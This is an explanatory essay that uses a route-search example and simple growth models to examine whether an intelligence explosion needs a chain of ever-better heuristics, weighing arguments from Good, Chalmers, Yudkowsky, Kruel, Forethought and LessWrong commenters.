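# Does an intelligence explosion need heuristics that design ever better heuristics?

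## Heuristics, search and self-improving machines

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to far beyond human ability, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. One dispute about whether it could happen concerns how a machine would find ways to improve itself. On one view, a machine can keep improving itself quickly only if it has a method for finding better methods of discovery, then an even better one, and so on, and nothing guarantees that such a series exists. The main reply is that searching through possible designs may take so little computation that the machine doesn't need such a series. Both positions rest on a few ideas about search, which can be explained using the example of a delivery van.

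### Searching a design space

Suppose a dispatcher wants the shortest route for a van that leaves its depot, visits 15 addresses and returns. Each order of the addresses is one possible design. A system's design space is the set of all its possible designs, which a search explores for better ones. Here it contains about 1.3 trillion orders (15 × 14 × 13 and so on down to 1). Blind trial means trying orders without guidance and keeping the shortest so far. A computer that measures a million routes per second would need about 15 days to try them all, and adding a sixteenth address would increase that to eight months.

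Now suppose the 15 addresses fall into three neighbourhoods of five, and the dispatcher adds a rule that the driver must finish one neighbourhood before starting the next. About 10 million orders satisfy this rule, roughly one in 126,000, and the same computer can check them in ten seconds. The rule is a heuristic, a rule or method that makes a search succeed sooner than blind trial but doesn't guarantee success. The shortest route might skip an address beside the main road and return to it on the way home, and the rule would exclude that route.

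A dispatcher learns such rules from experience, and a program could learn them too. It could compare last year's best routes with the mediocre ones, propose rules that the best ones obey, try each rule on a fresh month of deliveries and keep whichever cuts the search time most. The product of this program is a rule, and the rule in turn helps to produce routes. A heuristic whose product is a better heuristic is a meta-heuristic, in the sense that matters for self-improving machines. (Operations research uses the same word for something else, general-purpose search methods such as simulated annealing.)

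In *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980), the computer scientist Douglas Lenat argues that a useful heuristic must specify when it applies. "Combine two operations and study the result" is useless advice to a mathematician, because there are far too many pairs to combine. It becomes useful if, for example, it is limited to pairs where both operations have already proved valuable and the results of one can serve as inputs to the other.

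Lenat also argues that heuristics become less useful as a field changes. The rules for planning a trip from San Francisco to Bern, for example, have changed a great deal in a century. A researcher who keeps a fixed set of rules in a changing field will make useful discoveries more and more slowly, and eventually does better to look for new heuristics. When those also become hard to find, it helps to look for a new way of representing the problem, as when a dispatcher replaces a list of addresses with a street map. Lenat's main evidence is a single program, AM, which explored elementary set theory. Its progress began to slow once it reached advanced number theory, but this evidence comes from one area of mathematics and does not establish a general law.

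Lenat proposed searching for new heuristics by treating heuristics as one more field of knowledge for heuristics to explore. On this view, meta-heuristics need no special machinery. One of his rules for specialising a complicated thing is to find the part that uses the most resources and replace it with several more specialised alternatives. The rule works on a laboratory procedure, a mathematical function or a heuristic, possibly including itself. Lenat later tested the idea in EURISKO, a program that wrote heuristics of its own.

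### The improver

The program that finds rules for the dispatcher is the improver, the part of a system that proposes and selects changes, while the program that plans routes does the ordinary task. Recent AI systems often make this division explicit. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a task agent, which solves the problem at hand, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. *RSIFlow* (2026) has the same two parts, but the language model underneath its improver stays fixed and only the harness changes, meaning the skills, plans and actions around the model. *Learning from Revision Consequences* (2026) treats the improver as an object that a system can store, revise and pass on.

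Plenty of software improves itself using a method that stays the same. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) counts an agent as self-improving if it makes lasting changes to its own components based on signals from its own runs, such as test results or critiques. A route planner that receives a better rule each month from the same rule-finder fits that description. Recursive self-improvement is narrower, because the improvement must also increase the system's ability to make further improvements. The route planner would qualify once its rule-finder became better at finding rules. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) likewise distinguishes improvement under a fixed method from improvement of the method, and sensibly adds that the changed method must govern the next attempts.

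A program can improve its own code without becoming better at finding improvements. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, considers what happens when a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster is applied to its own code. In his hypothetical figures, the first pass might speed it up by 20%, the second by 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. The faster version does the same work in less time, but it has no new methods for speeding programs up, so it soon runs out of improvements to make. Yampolskiy says recursive self-improvement requires that a system "gets better at getting better".

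### What Good's argument leaves open

Good described the mechanism in 1959, as Muehlhauser notes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), but the version usually quoted is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). There, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argues, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. He concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

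Good's argument concerns what the machine could do, and he does not estimate how long any of the later designs would take. He guesses at the cost of only the first ultraintelligent machine. If people could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, he thinks it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

An intelligence explosion requires improvements to come quickly. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design its successor, and each new machine works twice as fast as the one before. If every design takes the same amount of work, the waits are 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and their total never exceeds two years. If every design takes four times as much work as the last, the waits are 1, 2, 4 and 8 years, and so on, and the tenth successor arrives after 1,023 years. In both cases every machine designs a better one, as Good expects,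 but the second is too slow to call an explosion.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tries to state the argument more exactly. He goes from human-level AI to AI that exceeds the most intelligent human, then to superintelligence, which he places as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The last step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the argument's most crucial assumption. To show that the explosion would also be fast, he adds that machines beyond the human level will run on hardware much faster than brains. Faster hardware does shorten every step, but in the thousand-year history the machines already doubled in speed at each step and the work still grew faster. Chalmers's extra assumption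 therefore cannot establish a fast explosion without some limit on how fast the work grows.

### Linear, exponential and faster

Much of the debate turns on the shape of a growth curve. The table shows three, each starting from an ability of 1.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (add 1 each year) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Exponential (double each year) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
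| Faster than exponential (multiply by 2, then 4, then 8, then 16) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, and exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In faster-than-exponential growth, the factor rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The equation dx/dt = c·xᵃ covers all three, where x is ability, t is time, c is a constant and the exponent a sets how strongly the rate of improvement depends on present ability. If a is 0, the rate doesn't depend on ability and growth is linear. If a is between 0 and 1, growth speeds up in absolute terms, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If a is 1, growth is exponential. If a is above 1, x goes to infinity in a finite time.

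Some of the early excitement came from that last case. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, in which machines of human ability double their own speed after two years, again after one year, then after six months, three months and six weeks. If the waits keep halving, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers acknowledges that physical limits prevent any real machine from reaching infinity, and that the argument can show at most that speed and intelligence might approach those limits.

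Exponential growth can be fast enough to count as an explosion. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates a return on investment with the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led to an average of k new neutrons. With a k of 1.0006, the pile's output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. But the pile depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge late, from the decay of fission products. With the same k for the prompt neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would still have been exponential, with the same factor per generation, but 1,200 times as fast. Good's argument also leaves out the length of a generation, and without it we can infer little about speed from the gain per generation.

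Yudkowsky reserves "intelligence explosion" for a k well above 1. He calls the process combustion when k is barely above 1 and a fizzle when it is below 1. In his example of a fizzle, returns grow only with the logarithm of the work put in. There, 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 3, reinvesting that gain raises it to 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. A nuclear pile with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially, however large k is. Other writers use "explosion" for faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, so two people who disagree about whether an explosion is coming may be arguing about different curves.

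Chalmers's argument requires a sequence of steps, each at least a certain size, with enough of them to reach superintelligence in a bounded time. It doesn't depend on either curve in particular. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 answer to his commentators, he takes "soon after" to mean roughly within decades. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase in some ability and each step adds 10%, then 49 steps are enough. Spread over 30 years, that is one step about every seven months, with no acceleration.

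Chalmers's argument depends on each step having a minimum size. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can go on forever without passing some limit. He is right about such a series. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, the total never gets much beyond 21%. Chalmers correctly answers that his definition excludes shrinking steps, but the disagreement then becomes whether real machines would keep producing steps of the required size. He concedes that this question is difficult and that he has no knockdown argument.

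### Methods, hardware and copies

The dispatcher who waits 15 days for a route can speed up the search in three ways. A computer ten times as fast would cut the wait to a day and a half. Ten ordinary computers, each checking a tenth of the routes, would do the same. The neighbourhood rule cuts it to ten seconds. Self-improving AI can likewise improve through more or faster hardware, more copies at work, and better methods.

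The new computer and the neighbourhood rule behave differently as problems grow. A sixteenth address multiplies the number of routes by 16, which more than cancels the computer's tenfold gain. With the neighbourhood rule, the search still takes only about a minute. Real problems are rarely this tidy, but some show the same pattern. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad cites a finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go and protein folding.

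Adding copies also helps little when each step depends on the one before. Ten computers can divide a list of routes among themselves because no route depends on another, but ten designers who must each wait for the previous one's result are hardly faster than one.

Whether hardware counts towards recursive self-improvement depends on how the system gets it. Yampolskiy excludes buying more memory, because that doesn't make the system better at improving itself, but he would include engineering a faster type of memory. Improvements in methods and hardware also reinforce each other. A better method might produce a faster chip, which would let more copies of the system search for the next method.

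In his reply to McDermott, Chalmers holds that faster hardware and more copies could produce something close to a superintelligence even if better methods ran out. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. If he is right, an argument that better methods must run out would not rule out machines pulling well ahead of people. It would bear more directly on whether they could keep accelerating afterwards.

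## The argument that an explosion needs a chain of better heuristics

Anyone who looks for ways to improve a thing tends to find the easy ones first. A machine that improves itself would presumably do the same, and would then have to search harder for each new improvement. It could keep up its pace only if its ways of searching kept getting better too. No single author states the whole argument built on this idea, but several state parts of it. In its strongest form, it runs:

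1. A machine finds improvements to itself by searching a design space.
2. Each improvement takes more search to find than the one before, by a roughly constant factor.
3. A machine that always searches with the same heuristic therefore takes longer and longer over each improvement.
4. One better heuristic shortens all later searches in the same proportion, which postpones the slowdown but doesn't end it.
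5. Lasting acceleration needs a chain of heuristics whose power grows exponentially, and faster than the difficulty grows.
6. Nothing guarantees that such a chain exists.

An intelligence explosion is therefore not guaranteed. It could still happen, but anyone who predicts one needs a reason to expect a chain of better heuristics. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad makes the related criticism that the hypothesis rests on "undersupported growth assumptions".

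The claim that improvements come from search is hard to dispute if search includes everything from blind trial to expert judgement. An engineer who goes straight to a good design is using her experience as a heuristic to skip thousands of bad ones.

The claim that improvements get steadily harder to find is more open to doubt. Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who says that there are often many easy improvements at the start and great difficulty afterwards. Yampolskiy has likewise said that later improvements are likely to be rarer and less significant. Neither gives a rate, and the argument depends on one. A discovery can also make the next few easier, as when a new way of representing a problem opens up an unexplored field, so a constant factor can at best be an average over many steps.

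Walsh distinguishes intelligence at a task from the capability to improve that intelligence. He objects that a more able machine is therefore not automatically a better searcher, so its improvements need not produce the chain. He is right that the two can differ, as they do in the route planner and its rule-finder, but they may largely coincide in a machine whose task is AI research.

In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) goes further than saying that nothing guarantees the chain, and argues that, under idealised assumptions and for one theoretical type of intelligence, an artificial general intelligence cannot create a more intelligent one without outside help.

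### A model of the waiting times

In a simple model of the argument, a machine's ability doubles with every step, and the first step takes one unit of time, perhaps a month. The length of each later step depends on two numbers. Difficulty growth, g, is the factor by which the search work needed for an improvement grows from one step to the next. Search growth, h, is the factor by which the search work done per unit of time grows from one step to the next. A heuristic that finds the same improvement in half as many trials counts as doing twice the work. If the first step is numbered 0, step n takes (g/h)ⁿ units of time.

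For example, if g is 2 and h is 1.5, step 3 needs 8 times as much work as step 0, but the machine works 3.4 times as fast, so the step takes 2.4 units of time. The table keeps g at 2 and varies h.

| Search growth (h) | First four waits | Time for ten steps | How ability grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,023 | Linearly |
| 1.5 | 1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.4 | About 50 | As time to the power 2.4 |
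| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | Exponentially |
| 4 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | About 2 | Faster than exponentially |

When h is below g, each wait is longer than the last and ability grows as a power of the elapsed time. With h at 1, the power is 1. After 1,023 units the machine is 1,024 times as able as at the start, and the next doubling takes another 1,024 units. With h at 1.5, doubling the elapsed time multiplies ability by about five. The machine never stops improving in either case.

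When h equals g, the waits stay the same and ability doubles every unit of time. When h is greater than g, the waits shrink. If h is 4, each wait is half as long as the one before, so in principle infinitely many steps fit into two units of time.

The ratio g/h determines the regime, so very different machines can have the same history. The machines that doubled in speed with each design while the work quadrupled, and took 1,023 years over ten designs, had g = 4 and h = 2. If each step multiplies ability by b, the model corresponds to the growth equation dx/dt = c·xᵃ with a = 1 + log(h/g)/log b. The four rows of the table give a values of 0, about 0.6, 1 and 2.

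The row in which h is 1 shows the slowdown under a fixed heuristic. It may understate that slowdown. If heuristics lose value as a field changes, as Lenat argued, h falls below 1. At h = 0.8, the same ten steps take about 6,400 units.

In the model, a single better heuristic only postpones the slowdown, but the delay can be long enough to matter. Suppose that after ten steps the machine finds a heuristic that cuts every later search to a hundredth of the time it would otherwise take. The next step takes about 10 units instead of 1,024, but the waits keep doubling, and seven steps later they are back above 1,000. A heuristic that cut every search to a millionth would let the machine double its ability twenty more times in about the time the next doubling alone would otherwise have taken. The machine would then be about a million times as able as when it found the heuristic, and the return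 of the slowdown might matter little to people living alongside it.

The effect of a small difference between g and h can be hard to see at first and enormous later. With g still at 2, ten steps take about 13 units if h is 1.9 and about 8 if h is 2.1. Fifty steps take about 228 units in the first case and 19 in the second. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, warns that behaviour near the borderline depends on fine differences, while the available measurements of AI ability are rough and noisy.

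Even a perfect chain would not keep the waits shrinking forever. Forethought considers it very unlikely that anyone can bring the generation time, which is the time for one trip round the feedback loop, arbitrarily close to zero. Its examples range from seconds, for redesigning the software around a model, to decades, for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines. Suppose the first step takes a year and h is 4, so that the waits run 12 months, 6, 3 and 1.5. If no step can take less than a month, every later step takes a month. However good the next heuristic is, growth then stops accelerating and becomes a very fast exponential, with ability doubling every month.

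### The chain need not always be exponential

The argument demands an exponential chain because it assumes that difficulty rises exponentially. If difficulty rises more slowly, a weaker chain will do.

Suppose the work rises by the same amount each time, so that ten steps need 1, 2, 3, ..., 10 units of work. A machine with a fixed heuristic finishes them in 55 units of time, compared with 1,023 if the work doubles at each step. For the waits to stay constant, and growth to be exponential, each new heuristic need only add the same amount to the machine's search speed. If the work doesn't rise at all, a fixed heuristic already gives exponential growth, and any steady gain in search speed gives acceleration.

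The roboticist Hans Moravec calculated how much gain is needed for the most extreme case, in which infinitely many steps fit into a finite time. According to Forethought, he first found that a linear rise in machine speed is not enough, but a quadratic rise, which is slower than exponential, is. With a linear rise, the waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the total grows without limit. With a quadratic rise, they are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the total never exceeds 1.65. Moravec was modelling faster machines, but the sums are the same for better heuristics.

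Difficulty could also rise faster than exponentially, and then even a chain of heuristics that improved exponentially would fail. In the delivery problem, each new address multiplies the number of routes by a larger factor than the last, and the sixteenth multiplies it by 16. If the search tried routes blindly, a chain that made it ten times as fast with each new address would already be falling behind at that point.

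The size of g matters as well as the shape of the curve. Suppose each of Chalmers's 49 steps of 10% takes 5% more work than the last. If the first takes a month, a machine with a fixed heuristic completes them all in under 17 years. That is soon enough for Chalmers, and it happens without acceleration or a chain of better heuristics. If each step instead takes twice the work of the last, the 49 steps take 47 trillion years. The claim that "each improvement is harder to find than the last" is compatible with both outcomes unless it includes a figure for g.

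Any such figure depends on what counts as a step. If someone divides each doubling of ability into two equal steps, a g of 2 becomes a g of 1.41. Whether growth is exponential also depends on the scale. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if one measures intelligence by its logarithm. Forethought gives the example of computer chess, which has improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, while the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, because Elo is a logarithm of playing strength. Changing the scale does not change the time between particular machines, however, so the chain argument is stronger when its defenders talk about how long the next machine will take than when they talk about the shape of the intelligence curve.

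### Better heuristics and more trials

Better heuristics make each trial in a search more productive, while faster hardware and extra copies let a machine run more trials. If the productivity of a trial grows by a factor q from one step to the next, and the number of trials per unit of time grows by a factor m, then the search's output per unit of time grows by a factor h = q × m.

In the example where g is 2, a machine that runs the same number of trials at every step has an m of 1, and its heuristics must become twice as good at each step just to keep the waits constant. If its trials grow by half at each step, its heuristics need to improve by only a third. If its trials double, the waits stay constant with the same heuristics. If m is above 2, the machine accelerates even if its heuristics never improve.

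Lasting acceleration therefore needs a chain only if m stays at or below g. The argument is usually made with the unstated assumption that m stays at 1, meaning that a machine that doubled in ability would still run its experiments at the same rate. Yudkowsky identifies "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue for an intelligence explosion, and he includes investment in more computing power and faster computers as well as in better algorithms, whereas the chain argument covers only algorithms.

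At the opposite extreme, a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff has a runaway explosion with no improvement in heuristics. In Forethought's account, AI researchers take over the work of doubling computer speed. Each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the waits keep halving, as they do in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. Here g is 1, m is 2 and q is 1. Forethought objects that real chip progress has required more and more labour and capital, which means that g is above 1. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, Solomonoff's researchers would only double computer speed at a steady pace.

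A defender of the chain argument can weaken it to say that better heuristics must make up only the part of the rising difficulty that more trials do not cover. This version is much harder to reject, because more trials require building computers and paying for them and their electricity. But it is no longer an argument about heuristics alone, and it has force only to the extent that trials are expensive.

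### Kruel's searchlight

The closest early statement of the comparison between g and h is in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), which the blogger Alexander Kruel posted on LessWrong, a forum where many members took the intelligence explosion seriously. Kruel complains that believers treat intelligence as a black box that pours out novelty, and assume that more intelligence shortens the distance between discoveries. He thinks intelligence is "merely an effective searchlight for unknown unknowns", meaning discoveries that nobody yet knows to look for. For an explosion, each increase in intelligence would have to extend the searchlight's reach by much more than it increased the distance to the next discoveries. He sees no good reason to assume that it would.

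In the model's terms, the reach of the beam grows with h and the gaps grow with g. Kruel asks for slightly more than is needed, since any lasting excess of h over g produces acceleration, and equality is enough for exponential growth. He doesn't mention a chain of heuristics or claim that one must be exponential, and he doesn't estimate either rate. His passage works well as a demand for evidence, but it gives no evidence that the gaps outgrow the beam.

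He doubts that intelligence has much advantage over blind evolution in finding anything really new, because he thinks both rely on "dumb luck" to do so. He grants that intelligence has goals, plans ahead, experiments directly, copies other solutions and can cross gaps where every small change makes things worse, which evolution cannot. But he thinks a dramatic improvement in intelligence would require discovering something really new. His example is flight, where he says engineers have never got far ahead of nature. A harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight and snatch its cargo from a mountainside. Commenters replied that this comparison favours small animals, because strength does not keep up with weight as things get bigger, and that cars, trains and boats outrun any animal.

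Kruel adds an economic reason, missing from the chain argument, why a machine might not use such a chain even if one exists. If the next gain in intelligence takes more resources than it is worth, a rational machine will work on its goals with the intelligence it has, or put those resources into something more useful, such as better sensors.

His *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012) addresses heuristics more directly. It imagines uploading a Babylonian mathematician to a supercomputer, and doubts that the extra computing power would let him reach modern science by brute force. Better algorithms, it says, are hard to find because they are not "signposted" in the space of possible solutions. It suspects that natural selection is the only heuristic for discovering unknown unknowns. If that were right, a chain of heuristics for discovery could hardly get started.

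But Kruel also gives trials a large role, since he says important discoveries come from exploring many unpromising routes at the same time. For example, nobody foresaw that Benoît Mandelbrot's work on fractals would later give film-makers their artificial landscapes. If discovery is mostly luck, more trials should produce more discoveries, and a machine that can run more trials has less need of a clever heuristic. Kruel answers that this assumes, without proof, that technology and resources would allow evolution to be sped up considerably. He also stresses the need for feedback from the real world, which faster thinking does not speed up. Both are claims about how fast m can grow.

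### The replies to Kruel

In the comments under Kruel's 2011 post, one reader addressed this weakness most directly, arguing that evolution produced intelligence by trial and error, without foreseeing it, and that further improvement could use the same method, "just faster". The reply is correct but incomplete, because a single speed-up has the same effect as a single better heuristic. With g at 2, running the trials a thousand times as fast allows about ten more steps before the waits are as long as they were before. Trial and error could sustain an explosion only if the trials kept getting faster.

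Another commenter argued that human research produces more innovation where there are more scientists, where they are more able and better connected, and where they have more time to think, and that AI could increase all of these without being superhuman. A sceptic in the same thread answered that some major universities now have more scientists than existed at any time in the nineteenth century, yet nobody keeps producing ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations. The size of an idea is a loose measure, and a field can only discover evolution once. Still, the comparison supports a g above 1 and shows why adding researchers can bring more discoveries without bringing acceleration.

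A third reader recalled someone's claim that a powerful enough intelligence could search all of design space and so would not need luck. Literally searching all of it is infeasible, because even a program only 300 bits long has about 10⁹⁰ possible versions, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Another commenter made a better objection. A patient calculator can grind out the ten-billionth digit of pi, but an intelligent one would find a way to compute it in about a minute on a desktop computer. A search's success depends on how much of the space it can safely skip, so it still needs a heuristic. A more defensible version of the claim is that a machine searches only a small part of the space but can do so with little computation.

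The thread also contains a stronger argument for Kruel's side than his own. A commenter noted that designing circuits and managing memory both involve versions of hard mathematical problems, including the travelling-salesman problem, which is the dispatcher's problem with the van. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case of these problems quickly, and many mathematicians suspect that none exists. If so, improvements to hardware and software might soon run into diminishing returns. The same commenter also gave reasons why this might not happen. The cases that come up in practice may be easier than the worst ones, or regular enough for a shortcut, as the van's addresses were when they fell into neighbourhoods. Designers also rarely need the best possible circuit. The difficulty of the general problems is therefore only weak evidence about whether a self-improving machine could find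 the particular shortcuts it would need.

In one exchange close to the central dispute, a commenter argued that any machine more intelligent than its designer proves that general intelligence can design its own superior, so the new machine will probably do the same, and do it better. The reply, which began "This does not follow", was that designing a superior might get harder each time. The reply is correct, because the first success shows that one step was possible but gives no information about g. The same commenter later argued instead that once a better design exists, anyone can copy it more or less indefinitely. This is an advantage over human genius, which nobody can copy, and it raises m. How much it helps depends on how well the copies can divide up the next search.

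Others in the thread thought that the danger did not depend on endless improvement. One wrote that growth might well stop at some ceiling, but that unless the ceiling was exceptionally close to the human level, the machine could still end up as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. Another suggested that recursion was also unnecessary if machines with the minds of brilliant people came to outnumber humans by 10,000 to one. Neither estimated how long either outcome would take. The chain argument, even if entirely right, would not refute these replies, because neither assumes that acceleration will last.

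## The case that searching for designs could be cheap

Natural selection produced the human brain through blind variation, without any understanding of brains. People who expect an intelligence explosion often take this as a sign that a machine could improve its designs without a chain of better heuristics. They add that checking a design can be much easier than inventing one, and that a machine can try more designs by running faster and in more copies. Chalmers and Yudkowsky make most of these points, although neither relies on this kind of search alone. Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to keep finding better methods, and Yudkowsky expects better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware.

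### What evolution achieved with one method

Chalmers argues that human-level AI is possible because evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, and people, who have forethought, should be able to do the same much faster. For the chain argument, it matters more that evolution's method, according to Yudkowsky, stayed essentially constant throughout mammalian evolution. Mutation alters genes at random, sexual reproduction shuffles them, and selection keeps the versions whose carriers leave more offspring. If this process kept producing increasingly intelligent animals at a steady pace, a fixed heuristic was enough.

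Evolution was also a very inefficient heuristic. By Yudkowsky's figures, a mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage has only a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000. Evolution also cannot aim at a distant goal, whereas an engineer can imagine a finished design and build it. For example, freely rotating wheels are efficient, and one exists inside a molecule that cells use to make fuel, but animals almost never grow them because the intermediate forms are hard to evolve.

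Yudkowsky then argues that evolution did not slow down as brains improved. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. Brains grew about fourfold over that time, and he reads their growth as steady or slightly accelerating. He also notes that the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being worth that energy, he argues, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, but they grew. In the model's terms, a fixed method has a search growth (h) of about 1, so steady progress would mean that difficulty growth (g) was also about 1.

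This record is too short to support a precise estimate. A fourfold increase is only two doublings, and nobody has a scale of intelligence that covers both *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. Difficulty could also have risen unnoticed if selection for intelligence became stronger at the same time, which is likely once hominids competed mainly with their brains. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably intensified, but he replies that difficulty cannot have risen steeply, because mutations with tiny benefits rarely spread. If the advantage fell from 3% to 0.03%, the chance of spreading would drop from 6% to 0.06%, and the time needed would rise a hundredfold. That is a good argument against a large g, as long as the benefit to survival and reproduction reflects the gain in intelligence. He admits that it might not, because a tiny gain in intelligence can bring a large reproductive advantage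 if everyone wants the cleverest available mate.

Some of the human advantage may also come from speech and writing, which let knowledge accumulate across generations. No later improvement to the brain could repeat the gain from first acquiring language. Yudkowsky replies that people may have barely crossed this threshold, since they still cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another, as machines might.

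### A planet where the search succeeded

Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that anyone who asks how hard it is to evolve intelligence must live on a planet where it evolved. Even if it evolved on only one suitable planet in a billion, the inhabitants of that planet would see the same success as they would if it evolved on all of them. Evolution's success on Earth alone is therefore weak evidence that the search was easy.

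The timing of the steps gives better evidence. Yudkowsky, summarising Shulman and Bostrom's analysis, imagines a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Every lock takes longer than five hours on average, so nearly all the lockpickers fail. Among the few who succeed, a lock that takes 100 hours on average will have taken about as long as one that takes ten, because nobody who spent longer could have finished. Hard steps in evolution should likewise be spread fairly evenly over a planet's history. Life on Earth is around four billion years old, so a hard step would typically have taken hundreds of millions of years, far longer than the five million or so since *Australopithecus*. Yudkowsky concludes that the hard steps, if there were any, probably came much earlier, for example at the origin of life or of multicellular organisms.

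Other intelligent animals provide a second check. Shulman notes in a set of slides that octopuses, crows and elephants seem to have evolved their intelligence fairly easily from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. This might mean that human-level intelligence is also easy to evolve. But the last step, from crow-level to human-level intelligence, might still have been hard, or the flatworm's nervous system might, by luck, have been unusually easy to extend. The timing argument makes a hard last step unlikely if that step began with apes, but the argument is weaker if it began with the first animal as intelligent as a crow, because the step may then have taken much longer. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers relies mainly on the prospect of simulating a human brain and gives the evolutionary argument only a secondary role.

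Selection effects matter less for designs beyond the human level. Observers can exist without superhuman intelligence, so their existence is little evidence of how hard the next steps are. Evolution hasn't taken those steps, so it provides no direct evidence about them either. Yudkowsky sees no reason for difficulty to rise sharply just after the human level. Chalmers argues that "computational space is vast" and that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to its limits. They are probably right that better designs exist, but that doesn't establish how many trials it would take to find one.

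Repeating evolution's search would take a vast amount of computation. According to LessWrong's wiki, Shulman and Bostrom estimate that it would take more than a century of Moore's law to match the computation involved in the entire evolution of intelligence. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ in a century. An intelligent designer could avoid much of evolution's waste, and Yudkowsky expects engineers to find each step easier than natural selection did. But they would save effort by using foresight and abstraction, which are themselves heuristics. Evolution suggests that one fixed method can produce intelligence given an enormous number of trials. To do the same with far less computation, a machine would need a much better method, but perhaps only one rather than a series of ever better ones.

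### Checking a design and leaping to a new one

Some searches take little computation because a bad proposal can be rejected almost instantly. The dispatcher's computer can measure a route in a millionth of a second, even though finding the shortest one takes days. A machine with a quick and reliable test can make progress even if most of its proposals are poor, because it only has to find that a new design beats the old one, not prove that it is the best possible. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program that evolves computer code, uses such a test to make progress with a language model's suggestions, even though many of them fail.

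An improver takes more computation to test than the things it produces. To test a rule for planning routes, the dispatcher's program uses it on, say, 30 days of deliveries. To test a new rule-finder, the program must let it produce perhaps 100 rules and then try each of those for 30 days, for a total of 3,000 route searches. A machine could therefore need little computation to test improvements to its ordinary work but much more to test improvements to its ability to improve itself, which are the only ones that make later improvements easier to find.

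Hill-climbing, a search that makes one small change after another and keeps those that help, can also stall. It stops at any design that every small change makes worse, even if a much better design lies a little further away. Chalmers thinks stalling is less likely when a design can vary in an enormous number of ways. If a design had 20 independent features, each with an even chance that no small change to it would help, the search would be stuck on all 20 only about one time in a million. Features of real machines interact, so the true chance may be much higher.

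Chalmers adds that designers can use "hill-leaping" as well as hill-climbing. In hill-leaping, a designer sees a promising region some distance away and goes straight to it. An engineer can design a rotating wheel this way, for example, skipping the useless intermediate forms. Leaping can make a search much shorter, but the designer still needs good heuristics to know where to leap. Chalmers allows that some regions may be out of reach of both methods, though he expects the two together to get far beyond ordinary human ability.

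### Faster machines and more copies

Chalmers calls it a speed explosion when faster machines design still faster ones, and a population explosion when the number of AI researchers rises rapidly. A speed explosion could happen without any gain in intelligence, but he thinks it would work particularly well combined with an intelligence explosion. Suppose each machine does two years of work, measured by its own clock, to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Each step then takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, and in principle infinitely many steps fit into four years.

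The machines become 100 times as intelligent in 49 steps. The first ten steps take almost the whole four years, and the other 39 fit into the last day and a half. Each step adds only 10% to the machines' intelligence, so the acceleration comes entirely from the machines working faster. Like Solomonoff's model, the example assumes that every step takes the same amount of work.

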